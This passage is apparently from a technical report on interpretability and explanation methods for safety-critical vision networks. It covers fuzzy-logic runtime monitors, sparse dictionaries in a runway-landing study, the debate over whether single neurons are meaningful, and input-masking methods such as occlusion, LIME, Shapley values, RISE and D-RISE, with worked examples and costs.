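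Schwalbe also built proxy models, simple sets of rules that take the concept models' outputs and imitate the detector. People can read the rules to look for bad ones. The proxies matched the networks closely in the experiments, but they may behave differently from the networks on images unlike those used for the comparison, so an assessor who approves the rules has approved only the proxy.

The remaining checks use fuzzy logic, in which a statement can be partly true. In one common definition, the truth of "if this is an eye, it belongs to an obstacle" is 1 − e + e·o, where e is the concept model's value for "eye" and o is the detector's value for "obstacle" at the same place. If both are 0.9, the rule's truth is 0.91. If o falls to 0.1, the truth drops to 0.19. The detector needs no retraining, and the score can be computed on test data or in the moving car. Schwalbe reports that it uncovered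 a substantial number of errors at runtime.

Here, the gap between what the network encodes and what it uses helps the engineer. A low score can mean that an inner layer contained evidence of a person that the final output did not reflect. It can also mean that the concept model mistook a headlight for an eye, so this kind of monitor is subject to the errors of every concept model in its rules.

### Superposition and sparse dictionaries

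Probes and concept vectors can find only concepts that the analyst thought to label. Sparse dictionaries are used to look for candidate concepts without labels. They are meant to address the problem that many units seem to be polysemantic, meaning that they are active for several unrelated things. The leading explanation has been superposition, the hypothesis that a network encodes more features than it has units by giving each feature a direction in the space of activations.

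A layer can encode three features in two numbers, using directions 120 degrees apart: "person" as (1, 0), "stripes" as (−0.5, 0.87) and "wheelchair" as (−0.5, −0.87). A later unit reads a feature by taking the weighted sum along its direction and setting negative values to zero. If only "person" is present, the readings are correctly 1, 0 and 0. If "person" and "stripes" are both present, the activations add up to (0.5, 0.87), and each of the two features reads as 0.5 instead of 1 because they interfere with each other. The encoding therefore works well only if few features are present at once, and neither number has a specific meaning on its own.

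A sparse dictionary tries to undo this packing by writing each list of activations as

h ≈ c₁d₁ + c₂d₂ + … + cₘdₘ,

where the directions dⱼ, often called atoms, are the same for every image and nearly all the coefficients cⱼ are zero for any one of them. There are usually more atoms than activations. A sparse autoencoder learns the dictionary with a small second network. Its encoder computes the coefficients, c = max(0, Wh + b), and its decoder adds up the atoms to give a reconstruction ĥ. Training minimises

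‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(|c₁| + … + |cₘ|),

so that the reconstruction is accurate and the coefficients are few and small. Some versions instead keep only a fixed number of the largest coefficients. An older method, K-SVD, alternates between choosing a few atoms for each list of activations and adjusting the atoms to reduce the remaining error.

In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) list the three properties that these methods aim for: many more atoms than dimensions, atoms nearly at right angles to each other, and few atoms active at a time. None of these properties is defined in terms of human concepts, and they argue that a dictionary could have all three without corresponding to anything a person would recognise.

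### A runway network taken apart

In *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (May 2026), Valentin, Bruvik and colleagues applied a sparse dictionary to a safety task. Their network finds the four corners of a runway in an image taken on approach, and other software can then calculate the aircraft's position from them. For a typical approach and camera, errors of more than two pixels can shift the calculated position by hundreds of metres.

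The network is a vision transformer, adapted from the pretrained model DINOv2. It divides a 224 by 224 image into 256 patches and turns each into an embedding, a list of 384 numbers. The final stage, or head, is deliberately tiny. For each corner k it has one weight vector wₖ, computes wₖ·hₚ for every patch embedding hₚ, and converts the results into positive weights that add up to 1:

αₚₖ = exp(wₖ·hₚ) / Σ_q exp(wₖ·h_q).

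The predicted corner is the average of the patch centres under these weights. The head has only about 1,500 trainable parameters and can do little computation of its own, so the network's information about runways must be in the embeddings. On test images the median error was 1.9 pixels, but the mean was 4.4 because a minority of images had large errors. In many of these, the runway was heavily covered or partly out of view.

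Valentin and colleagues used K-SVD to fit 512 atoms, with up to eight per embedding. They fitted them to about 237,000 embeddings from the test images, choosing the patches to which the head gave most weight so that background patches would not far outnumber runway patches. The atoms accounted for more than 90% of the variance in a held-out batch.

The researchers then divided the atoms into content, the structure that the task requires, and style, the incidental appearance. The images came from a flight simulator, Google Earth Studio and two satellite-image services. All four sources show runways but look different. For each atom, the researchers measured how often it was active in each source and divided the standard deviation of the four rates by their mean. Atoms below the median ratio count as content and the rest as style, so half of the atoms are content by construction. In a slightly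 curated selection, content atoms were active on threshold markings, tarmac edges and horizon lines, and style atoms were active on rendering artefacts and ground textures.

To see which kind the head relies on, they gave each atom the score

‖Wdⱼ‖ × average of |cⱼ|,

where W stacks the head's four weight vectors. An atom scores high if the head's weights line up with it and it is often strongly active. Content atoms held 81.7% of the total, give or take 5.4 points over five training runs. Valentin and colleagues regard this as evidence that the network relies mainly on runway structure, and propose that any network of this kind should have to pass such a test.

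The figure is weaker evidence than it looks. The researchers also trained a version from random weights, without pretraining. Its content share was statistically the same, at 79.8%, but its median error was 3.2 pixels, so a share of around 80% is compatible with clearly worse performance. The score also measures an atom's weight rather than its effect on the prediction. If an atom is equally active in every patch, it adds the same amount to every wₖ·hₚ, which cancels out in the formula for αₚₖ and leaves the prediction unchanged, however high the atom's score. Removing atoms one at a time and measuring how far the predicted corners move would show the effect, but the researchers leave this to future work.

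They also built a runtime monitor, meant to reject a prediction when the network has not found the structure it needs. The monitor averages the patch embeddings under the head's own weights, breaks the average down into atoms, and records only which atoms are present (aⱼ = 1) or absent (aⱼ = 0). It then computes

p = σ(b + β₁a₁ + … + β₅₁₂a₅₁₂), with b ≤ 0 and every βⱼ ≥ 0.

With no atoms present, p is at most one half and the monitor favours rejection. Each atom can only raise p. A penalty on the βⱼ pushes most of them to zero. At the setting the researchers highlight, 34 atoms remained, and 78% of them were content atoms. The monitor's AUROC was 0.96, meaning that a randomly chosen acceptable image has a 96% chance of getting a higher p than a randomly chosen unacceptable one. Guessing would give an AUROC of 0.5.

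But the test was artificial, because the acceptable images were crops containing the runway and the unacceptable ones were crops from the same photographs with all four runway corners outside the frame. The result shows that 34 atoms are enough to tell whether the runway is in view. It doesn't show whether the monitor would reject an image where the runway is visible but the network has placed its corners 20 pixels off. That case is more dangerous because the output looks normal.

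Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) set a stricter standard in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, arguing that researchers should always judge monitors of a network's internal behaviour by whether the network's predictions were correct. In their runway-detection experiment, an image counts as dangerous if the detector misses the runway or reports one that is not there. They measure how many dangerous images the monitor rejects, how many it lets through, and how many safe ones it rejects. The test images include versions with fog, blur, noise and altered brightness, each at three strengths. The runway-corner network's minority of large errors already provides a suitable test, since a useful monitor should reject most of them.

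Valentin and colleagues list three further steps towards evidence fit for certification: formally specifying which atoms should be content for a given task, analysing how completely the dictionary covers the representation, and checking that the results are stable when the network is retrained. They add that the four image sources may share a quirk, such as clear skies, in which case atoms that respond to it would be mistaken for content. The median is a simple threshold, and the study covers only one task and one type of network. They also plan to combine the monitor with limits on the output error. The missing specification seems to merit the most attention, because without it an assessor has no requirement to verify the atoms against.

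### How far to trust a sparse dictionary

A dictionary may lack a wheelchair atom even if the network encodes wheelchairs. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built artificial activations from 3,200 known features, each a direction in a 100-dimensional space, with about 20 active at a time. They then trained four types of sparse autoencoder to recover these features. When some features were much rarer than others, as in real networks, all four autoencoders accounted for 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7–9% of the features and the fourth 43%. The recovered features were almost all among the most frequent, whereas the rare ones are often those that matter in a safety case.

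They then tested autoencoders on language models, whose true features are unknown. They compared normal autoencoders with versions in which part of the dictionary or encoder stayed at, or close to, its random starting values. The restricted versions scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for the normal ones, and 0.73 for editing the model's behaviour, against 0.72. A good score on these tests therefore does not show that an autoencoder has found the model's own features. However, the restricted versions could still learn a good deal, which makes the comparison weaker evidence against autoencoders than it first appears. In one version, the atoms had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting directions. An atom that meets this condition can still have a similarity of 0.6 with a true feature, which is far above chance in a space of more than 2,000 dimensions.

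Korznikov and colleagues also review criticisms made during 2025. Researchers reported that sparse autoencoders do not faithfully represent the model's computations, generalise poorly across tasks, perform worse than simpler methods in applications, and vary with their settings and random starting values. Another fault is feature absorption, in which a specific atom replaces a more general one on some inputs. For example, a "person" atom might stay inactive for people in wheelchairs because a "wheelchair user" atom is active instead. A runtime monitor that required the "person" atom to be active would then reject a correct detection.

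Chiaburu and colleagues tested whether the usual measures of dictionary quality agree for vision models. They trained autoencoders on patch embeddings from three vision models and added a measure borrowed from language research. A language model reads captions of the patches that activate an atom and proposes a concept, then uses that concept to predict the atom's activation on patches from other images. The score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations. They checked this score in a user study. The score did not correlate with the established measures, which did not correlate with each other either. A supplier could therefore report whichever measure gives its dictionary the best result.

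The methods still have defenders and practical uses. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), informal research notes from June, says sparse autoencoders have become a valuable tool. *From Activation to Intervention* lists results in which changing sparse features made vision models report fewer objects that were not there, or classify images better. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) cites evidence that the image model CLIP organises its representation along recognisable directions that sparse methods can recover. An engineer can use an atom that improves a detector without knowing whether it is one of the network's true features, but an assessor who wants to argue from the absence of an atom needs to know whether the atoms match those features.

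The failures also depend on the method. In the artificial test with equally common features, the TopK autoencoder, which keeps a fixed number of coefficients, recovered 99.9% of the features, while the other three autoencoders recovered almost none. The K-SVD dictionary for the runway network also limits the number of coefficients, and it has only a third more atoms than dimensions, whereas the artificial test had 32 times as many. The poor recovery rates therefore do not apply directly to this dictionary, but they do mean that explaining 90% of the variance is not, by itself, evidence that the 512 atoms are the right ones.

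### Whether single neurons are meaningful

In October 2026 Nick Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that single neurons mostly have clear meanings. If so, an assessor could examine them directly, without having to establish that a second, learnt model was faithful to the network. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, had helped to find some of the original evidence for superposition, including a neuron in Inception V1 that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

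Cammarata now thinks that evidence was misread. In the best-known example, a car feature seemed to spread into a set of unrelated dog neurons for storage, but no later unit reads that combination back out. The last layer of Inception V1 was unreadable because of flaws in its architecture and weak tools. Ordinary architectural improvements, with the same size and training data, made 99–100% of the neurons in that layer easy to interpret. Smaller versions had neurons for broader concepts, such as one for all cars, and did not mix unrelated concepts. Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, counting positive and negative activations separately. Cammarata presents this as a working hypothesis, and the figure depends on how one treats weak activations and what counts as one thing.

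*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a companion study from Goodfire, reports that in a related model, switching off the weakest 92.2% of the neuron activations studied raised prediction error by only 2.9%. Using written descriptions of the neurons, a second model distinguished passages that activate a neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. The researchers acknowledge that some neurons are polysemantic. Earlier that year, *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) showed that a language model's computation can be described as sparsely with neurons as with sparse autoencoders.

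In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, published by Anthropic in November 2026, Shone and Dunlap examined what a neuron contributes to the output as well as what activates it. One neuron was active both for a password-cracking tool called John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases it made the word "John" more likely, although its inputs alone would suggest that it was polysemantic. They found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. In Part 2, they used neurons to detect harmful text. The neurons usually did less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples, so an assessor who has labels may still do better with a probe.

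The main published challenge so far concerns scale. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated the switching-off test on 23 language models, allowing the same 2.9% rise in error. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5% as the models grew, but the number needed for each word or word fragment rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. Even if every neuron has a clear meaning, nobody can read that many for a single output. The study did not test the 90% estimate.

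Most of this evidence comes from language models. It conflicts with 2023 experiments on image networks by Zimmermann and colleagues, which found newer networks no easier to interpret than the original Inception V1 but did not test the improved version. Tigges and colleagues suggest that weak activations matter little, because neurons have most of their influence above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd. But in Zimmermann's study, people's understanding already broke down at the 99th percentile, well within the range Tigges and colleagues consider influential. Until someone runs a similar experiment on the improved networks, a safety engineer should treat the claim that their neurons are clear as promising but unproven.

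The answer may also differ between parts of a network. In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects superposition in a transformer's residual stream, the running list of numbers to which each layer adds its results, but not in the neurons within the layers. She argues that superposition everywhere would cause too much interference, and that the residual stream has the greater need for compression. The runway network's patch embeddings are the final output of such a stream, so a dictionary could be the right tool for them even if Cammarata is right about neurons.

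The same uncertainty affects neuron coverage, a test measure modelled on code coverage. It is the share of units whose activation exceeds a chosen threshold on at least one test image. Low coverage can show that the tests never exercised some part of the network. High coverage is much less informative, because the measure does not depend on whether the outputs were correct. It also counts units one at a time, while many failures come from combinations. If every test image shows a person on a striped crossing, the units for people and stripes all become active, so their coverage is complete even though no image shows a person on an unmarked road.

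## Masking inputs to find what drives an output

A probe or a sparse dictionary can show that a network encodes a concept, but showing whether an output depends on that concept requires an experiment. Input masking experiments on the image. The analyst covers part of it, runs the network again and measures how the output changes. The result is an output-level explanation, usually a heat map of the regions that mattered most. Many masking methods need only the network's inputs and outputs, so an assessor can use them without access to a supplier's weights.

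### Three choices in every masking method

*Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) examined 26 published explanation methods and found that three choices define each one: how to remove inputs, which output to observe and how to summarise the changes in that output.

To remove inputs, the analyst first divides the image into single pixels, square patches or superpixels, which are connected regions of similar pixels. The network needs a number at every pixel, so the analyst has to replace each removed piece with something else, such as grey or the same area from a blurred copy of the image. The replacement can itself affect the output.

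For a classifier, masking methods usually track the probability of one category. Some track the loss instead, which shows whether a piece of the input brings the output closer to the correct answer.

Choosing how to summarise the results is hardest, because pieces can work together or substitute for each other. An image with n pieces has 2ⁿ combinations of visible and hidden pieces. Let D be the set of all pieces, and let u(S) be the output when only the pieces in a subset S of D are visible. A method has to condense the values of u into one attribution per piece or into a set of decisive pieces.

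Any option for one choice can be combined with any option for the other two, and Covert and colleagues created more than 60 new methods by recombining them. Any of these choices can therefore make two heat maps of the same frame differ, so a developer who puts a heat map in a safety case should record all three.

### Covering one patch at a time

The simplest method is occlusion. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, moved a grey square across a photograph and recorded the probability of the correct category at each position. The attribution of piece i is the drop in the output when only that piece is hidden:

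aᵢ = u(D) − u(D without i).

A 224 by 224 pixel image divides into 196 squares, each 16 pixels wide, so the analyst needs 196 runs to cover each square in turn, plus one for the uncovered image. Overlapping squares give a smoother map but need more runs. A 64-pixel-wide square that moves eight pixels at a time has 441 positions.

In one photograph, the probability of "Pomeranian" fell sharply when the square covered the dog's face. With the face hidden and a ball still visible, the most probable category became "tennis ball". Covering a region can also raise the output. *Grad-CAM* (2016) suggests that such regions may contain evidence for a competing category. It compares squares from 10 to 90 pixels wide and finds 35 pixels a good compromise between sharp detail and a smooth map.

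### A detector with a redundant shortcut

Occlusion can miss a shortcut completely, as a small example shows. Suppose that a runway detector has only two inputs. The input x₁ measures how clearly the image shows the outline of a runway. The input x₂ measures how clearly it shows an artefact of the simulator that produced the training images, such as a faint line that the simulator draws beside every runway. Both range from 0 (absent) to 1 (clear), and the detector's "runway" score is

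f = 1 − max(0, 1 − x₁ − x₂).

In a typical simulator image, both inputs equal 1 and the score is 1. If the analyst masks the artefact by setting x₂ to 0, the score is 1 − max(0, 0), which is still 1. The score also stays at 1 if the analyst masks only the runway. Masking both lowers it to 0. Occlusion therefore gives each input an attribution of 0, although the artefact alone is enough for a confident detection.

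If fog makes the runway faint and x₁ is only 0.4, the artefact still keeps the score at 1 in the simulator. On a real approach, without the artefact, the score is 0.4. Tests in the simulator would therefore overstate how well the detector works in fog, and occlusion maps of clear simulator images would not reveal the artefact's effect.

Real images also contain much harmless redundancy. Covering 16 pixels of a runway's edge may change little because the rest of the edge remains visible. A larger square handles redundancy between neighbouring patches, but does not help if the artefact is in a far corner. Masking every pair of patches would expose any two that can replace each other, but would take 19,110 runs. Finding three such patches would require masking every triple, which would take more than 1.2 million runs.

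In a faster test, the analyst masks the part of the image that ought to matter, here the whole runway, and checks whether the detector still reports a runway. In the example, a score of 1 with the runway hidden shows that something else in the image is sufficient. The test takes one run per image, and the labelled data often includes the outline needed for the mask. The mask must not look like a runway itself, as a grey strip easily might.

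### LIME's local linear model

Hiding several pieces at once can reveal redundancy that single patches miss. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations, which fits a simple model to the results. The program divides the image into superpixels, greys out random selections of them and runs the network on each altered image. It then fits a weighted sum to the outputs by minimising

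Σ π(z) · (f(z) − b₀ − b₁z₁ − … − bₙzₙ)².

Here zᵢ is 1 if superpixel i is visible and 0 if it is grey, and f(z) is the network's output for the altered image. The weight π(z) = exp(−D²/σ²) shrinks as the distance D between the altered image and the original grows, so the fit is best near the original. The coefficient bᵢ is the attribution of superpixel i. LIME limits the number of superpixels in the explanation to keep it readable, and the published image example uses ten.

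The method also works on text, masking words instead of superpixels. Ribeiro and colleagues applied it to a classifier that separated newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy. For one post, the explanation showed that the output depended on words such as "Posting" and "Host". "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism group. The test posts contained the same words, so the shortcut also worked on them.

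Whether LIME reveals the simulator artefact depends on how it weights the masked images. Suppose that the analyst samples all four combinations of the two inputs equally often, and that LIME gives the intact image a weight of 1, an image with one input hidden a weight of q, and an image with both hidden a weight of q². The fitted attribution of each input is then q/(1 + q). This is 0.5 if all the images count equally (q = 1), but only 0.09 if q is 0.1. As q approaches 0, so does the attribution, because the only image in which the score changes has almost no weight in the fit. With a narrow neighbourhood (a small q), LIME therefore misses the shortcut almost as completely as occlusion does.

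Ribeiro and colleagues mention two other limits. If a network classifies photographs as "retro" because of their sepia tone, no choice of superpixels can explain it, because the tone is everywhere. A weighted sum may fit badly even for inputs close to the image. With q = 1 in the runway example, the fitted model predicts a score of 1.25 for the intact image, whose true score is 1. LIME can report how well its model fits the samples, and an assessor should ask for that figure alongside the heat map.

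### Shapley values

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide the proceeds of a joint effort among the players. For an image, the players are the pieces and the proceeds are the output. The analyst starts with everything masked, uncovers the pieces one by one, and credits each piece with the change in the output when it appears. The result depends on the order, so the Shapley value is the average over all possible orders. As a formula, it is

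φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ u(S with i) − u(S) ],

where the sum runs over every set S that leaves out piece i, |S| is the number of pieces in it, and n! is the number of ways to order n pieces.

The runway and the artefact can be added to the runway detector's input in only two orders. If the runway appears first, the score rises from 0 to 1 and the artefact then adds nothing. If the artefact appears first, it raises the score from 0 to 1 and the runway adds nothing. Each therefore has a Shapley value of (1 + 0)/2 = 0.5, and the artefact's nonzero value reveals the shortcut.

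Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, brought Shapley values and several other methods together under the name SHAP. They proved that, among explanations that add up one score per input, only Shapley values have all three of these properties: (1) the scores account exactly for the output; (2) an input missing from the original gets a score of zero; and (3) if the network changes so that an input contributes at least as much in every combination, its score does not fall. LIME's usual weights do not guarantee the first and third properties, as the prediction of 1.25 illustrates.

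Even with these properties, Shapley values do not fully describe a detector. The three detectors in the table have the same Shapley values when both inputs equal 1, but they behave very differently.

| Detector | Score with one input masked | Occlusion attribution of each input | Shapley value of each input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either input is enough: 1 − max(0, 1 − x₁ − x₂) | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Each adds half: (x₁ + x₂)/2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
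| Both are necessary: x₁x₂ | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |

The difference matters a lot for safety. The first detector will report a runway wherever the artefact occurs. The third will miss every real runway, because real images have no artefact. The Shapley values show that the artefact matters in all three cases, and the occlusion results show how it combines with the runway, so an assessor learns more by using both methods than by using only one.

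An exact calculation for 196 patches needs the output for all 2¹⁹⁶ sets of patches, or about 10⁵⁹ runs. In practice, the program samples random orders of the patches, and 100 orders need about 19,600 runs. In the runway example, where each order credits an input with either 0 or 1, an estimate from 100 orders would typically be off by about 0.05. *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016) reports that averaging over a small sample of orders works for small or nearly linear models but is much less accurate than regression for strongly non-linear ones.

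The regression method is Kernel SHAP. Like LIME, it fits a weighted sum to the outputs for masked images, but it gives a set of s visible pieces the weight

(n − 1) / [C(n, s) · s · (n − s)],

where C(n, s) is the number of sets of that size. Lundberg and Lee proved that with these weights the coefficients are the Shapley values. With four pieces, a set of one or three has a weight of 0.25, and a set of two has 0.125. Nearly empty images thus count as much as nearly complete ones, whereas LIME favours the nearly complete. This matters for redundant shortcuts, since an image in which little except the artefact is visible shows most directly that the artefact is sufficient.

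### Random masks

RISE, or randomised input sampling for explanation, has a simpler summary. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, generate random 7 by 7 grids in which each cell is hidden or visible with equal probability. The program enlarges each grid to the size of the image with soft edges, shifts it by a random number of pixels, and multiplies the image by it, so that hidden areas turn black. The importance of pixel p is roughly the average output over the masks that leave it visible:

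importance(p) ≈ [1 / (0.5·N)] · Σₖ f(image × Mₖ) · Mₖ(p),

where N is the number of masks and Mₖ(p) is the value of mask k at the pixel, from 0 for hidden to 1 for visible. Masking each pixel separately would need far more samples, and scattered changes to single pixels can alter a network's output in unrepresentative ways. The researchers used 4,000 masks for one network and 8,000 for another.

In one example, a network reported a cow in a photograph of sheep. The RISE map for "cow" highlighted a black sheep, which suggests that the training images contained too few black sheep. A developer can test that explanation by adding more pictures of black sheep to the training set.

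Importance values are informative only when compared across regions, because an irrelevant region can also have a high value. In the runway example, the score is 1 in every mask that leaves the runway visible, so the runway's importance is 1, and the same is true of the artefact. An irrelevant patch of sky is visible equally often in all four combinations of the runway and artefact being visible or hidden, so its importance is the average of 1, 1, 1 and 0, which is 0.75. Covert and colleagues point out that RISE does not account for the average output when a region is hidden. Subtracting that average would give 0.5 for the runway and the artefact and 0 for the sky.

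Petsiuk, Das and Saenko tested whether the highest point of each map fell inside a box that people had drawn around the object. On one dataset, RISE succeeded 87% of the time for an older network, VGG16, compared with 80% for the best method that uses the network's internals. For ResNet-50, RISE succeeded 89% of the time and the best such method 91%. They caution that this test favours maps that agree with people. If a network relies on the road to recognise cars, a faithful map should highlight the road and would fail the test. RISE maps can also be noisy, especially when objects in an image differ in size, because the method samples only a few thousand of the possible masks.

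### Explaining the boxes of an object detector

A pedestrian detector has no single probability to watch. It proposes many boxes, each with a position and a set of category probabilities, and the proposals change when part of the image disappears. Petsiuk, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Black-box Explanation of Object Detectors via Saliency Maps*, extended RISE to this case under the name D-RISE. For each masked image, the program compares every proposal with the detection that it has to explain and computes

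similarity = overlap × category match × objectness.

The overlap is the intersection over union of the two boxes. The category match compares their category probabilities, and objectness is the detector's estimate of how likely the box is to contain an object. A proposal with values of 0.8, 0.9 and 0.9 has a similarity of 0.65. The RISE calculation then uses the highest similarity among the proposals in place of the classifier's probability. A region can therefore be important because it supports the category, determines the edges of the box, or does both.

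An assessor can also use the correct box for a missed pedestrian as the target and find out which regions support it, whereas a gradient-based method may have no output to start from. In one photograph, the detector had missed a backpack, but the map still highlighted its straps. This suggests that the detector responded to the relevant features and that the failure came later in the processing. A map with no relevant regions would suggest that the network had never learnt the features, which calls for a different repair.

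Petsiuk and colleagues also trained a detector on images with a planted shortcut, a coloured dot at a top corner of the box around every fire hydrant and stop sign. On images without dots, its average precision (a standard measure of detection quality) was 11% lower for hydrants and 13% lower for stop signs than when it was trained without the dots. When the researchers moved the dot onto the background, the detector sometimes reported a hydrant there, and the D-RISE map highlighted the dot. This resembles the redundancy in the runway detector, since the network could often detect the object without the dot, but the dot alone could also trigger a detection. Moving the dot separated the two cues, so the map no longer split the importance between them.

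Averaging the maps for a category helps to find patterns that a single map cannot establish. The average map for sinks was bright above the bounding box because the detector used the tap, which the people labelling the images had left outside the box. A safety engineer would have to decide whether such context is acceptable, since using a tap to detect a sink is harmless but using painted stripes to detect a pedestrian is dangerous.

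### Learning the smallest decisive region

Another approach is to search for the best mask instead of sampling many. Fong and Vedaldi (2017), in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, give each pixel a mask value between 0 (fully blurred) and 1 (untouched) and adjust these values by gradient descent. They define two versions of the search. The "deletion game" looks for the smallest region whose removal destroys the output, by minimising

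λ · (amount removed) + f(masked image).

The "preservation game" looks for the smallest region that is enough to keep the output, by minimising

λ · (amount kept) − f(masked image).

In both, λ sets how heavily the search penalises a larger region. An unrestricted search tends to exploit quirks of the network. In one example, the mask added swirls along a cup's rim, which changed the classification without hiding the cup. Fong and Vedaldi therefore use a coarse 28 by 28 mask, penalise irregular shapes and shift the mask slightly at random during the search.

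For the category "chocolate sauce", the deletion mask highlighted a spoon rather than the jar of sauce. To check this, the researchers blurred each in turn, and blurring the spoon lowered the category's score more. They suspected that spoons were more common than jars in the training images for that category, and looking at some of those images appeared to confirm it.

The two games give different answers for the runway detector. If each input must be either kept or removed, deletion has to remove both the runway and the artefact, so it exposes the artefact. Preservation needs to keep only one, and either will suffice. It may keep the runway alone, and an assessor could then wrongly conclude that the detector relies on the runway. On ordinary photographs, *Interpretable and Fine-Grained Visual Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) found that deletion generally marks fewer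 pixels than preservation, because removing part of the evidence is usually enough to destroy it. A deletion mask that is unusually large compared with the preservation mask may therefore indicate redundancy.

Brinner and Zarrieß (2025), in *Model Interpretability and Rationale Extraction by Input Mask Optimization*, combine the games by requiring a mask that keeps the output high when only the marked region is visible and low when only the rest is visible. For the runway detector, marking the runway alone fails the second condition because the artefact, still visible in the rest of the image, would keep the output high. The search therefore has to mark both. The combined version is safer when an assessor wants to know everything that could trigger a detection.

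The penalty weight λ is arbitrary, and different values give masks that are hard to compare. *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks* (Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi, 2019) avoids this problem by fixing the mask's area. Its method searches for the 5% of the image that keeps the score highest, then repeats the search for 10%, 20% and so on. The explanation is the smallest area that reaches a chosen score, such as that of the whole image. For a photograph of a porcupine, about 15% of the image scored higher than the complete picture. A percentage is more definite than a coloured map, though a gradient search cannot guarantee that no smaller region would do.

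### What the methods cost

The table gives the number of runs for one 224 by 224 image. The rows for occlusion and Shapley values assume 16-pixel patches, and the others use published settings.

| Method | Runs of the network |
|---|---|
| Occlusion, one patch at a time | 196 |
| Occlusion, every pair of patches | 19,110 |
| Exact Shapley values | about 10⁵⁹ |
| Shapley values from 100 random orders | about 19,600 |
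| LIME | 1,000 to 5,000 |
| RISE | 4,000 to 8,000 |
| Learnt mask (Fong and Vedaldi) | 300 steps, each with a gradient |
| Fixed-area masks (Fong and colleagues) | 1,600 steps with a gradient for each area |

In 2016, LIME took about ten minutes to explain one output of an Inception network. D-RISE, with 5,000 masks, took 70 seconds per image for the detector YOLOv3 and 170 seconds for Faster R-CNN on one data-centre graphics processor. At the slower speed, a set of 1,000 frames would take about 47 hours. A developer can run this before release and shorten it with more processors, but even 70 seconds is too long for explaining outputs while a car is moving. Some methods train a second network to produce explanations in a single run, but an assessor must then check that network's accuracy as well.

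### Uses in driving and engineering

*Explainable AI for Object Detection from Autonomous Vehicles* (Hogan, 2025) adapts Kernel SHAP to road scenes. The method divides part of the image into superpixels, hides different combinations of them, and measures how similar the original bounding box is to the nearest box the detector still finds. To test the method, Hogan trained one detector on images with an artificial marker placed over cars, and a control detector on images without markers. If both detectors process the same marked car and the resulting importance map highlights the marker only for the detector trained with markers, the map reflects the network's behaviour and not just the marker's appearance. A supplier could run the same comparison before relying on any masking method.

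Factories also use object detectors to protect workers or inspect products. *On the Black-box Explainability of Object Detection Models* (2024) compares LIME, RISE, D-RISE and D-MFPP for industrial safety. It notes that LIME and RISE mainly explain an object's category and cannot explain the position of its bounding box. The position may matter more than the category for a machine that must stop when a hand comes within a certain distance.

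*Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) uses RISE, with 4,000 masks, as a control for methods that read a network's internals. Access to the internals has been useful if a method's maps are more faithful than those from RISE, but has added nothing to faithfulness if RISE does as well. The same control would suit a safety case in which a developer proposes a heat-map method designed for one type of network.

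Researchers also use masking on data other than photographs. In *Self-explainable Operator Learning for Discovering Spatial Patterns in Functional Data*, Alishiri and Arzani (2026) studied models of blood flow and unsteady aerodynamics. Their model sums contributions from separate regions, so it can be explained without masking, but they compared its explanations with those of Kernel SHAP, occlusion and Grad-CAM and found that they broadly agreed. Because the contributions are summed, one region cannot conceal another's contribution, so occlusion does not miss contributions through redundancy. They acknowledge that this transparency makes the model somewhat less flexible, and they warn that explanation methods often conflict when applied to opaque models.

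### What masking shows that internals do not

Zeiler and Fergus showed early on that a network's strongest internal response need not determine its output. For a photograph of a car, the most active set of units in the last convolutional layer responded to text on the car, but the probability of the correct category was most sensitive to the wheel. In another photograph, the most active units responded to people's faces, while the output depended on a dog. An assessor who looked only at the activations would have identified the wrong part of the image in both cases.

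Analysts can also test what influences an output by ablating a direction inside the network, but they have to find the direction first. Masking starts from regions of the image and captures a region's full effect on the output, including any effect through units that nobody has identified. It works the same way on convolutional networks and transformers, so an assessor can use it to compare an old detector with its replacement.

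Internal analysis is still necessary to find out which property of a region matters. If hiding a pedestrian removes the detection, the network might have relied on the human figure, a reflective jacket or the contrast with the road, since the mask removes all three. The analyst can change one property at a time, for example by recolouring the jacket, or test whether a concept direction for "jacket" affects the score. Zeiler and Fergus combined masking with internal analysis by covering the same part of the face in five pictures of dogs and measuring how the activations changed. In layer 5, hiding an eye or the nose changed the activations more consistently across the dogs than hiding random areas did. The layer apparently encoded these parts similarly in each dog, although nobody had labelled them in training.

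## The choice of replacement for a masked input

A masking method is meant to show what a network would have done without part of the image. But the analyst has to replace that part with something, and the resulting image may be unlike anything in the training data. If a grey square covers a pedestrian's legs and the network no longer detects the pedestrian, the cause may be the missing legs or the grey square, and the heat map looks the same in both cases.

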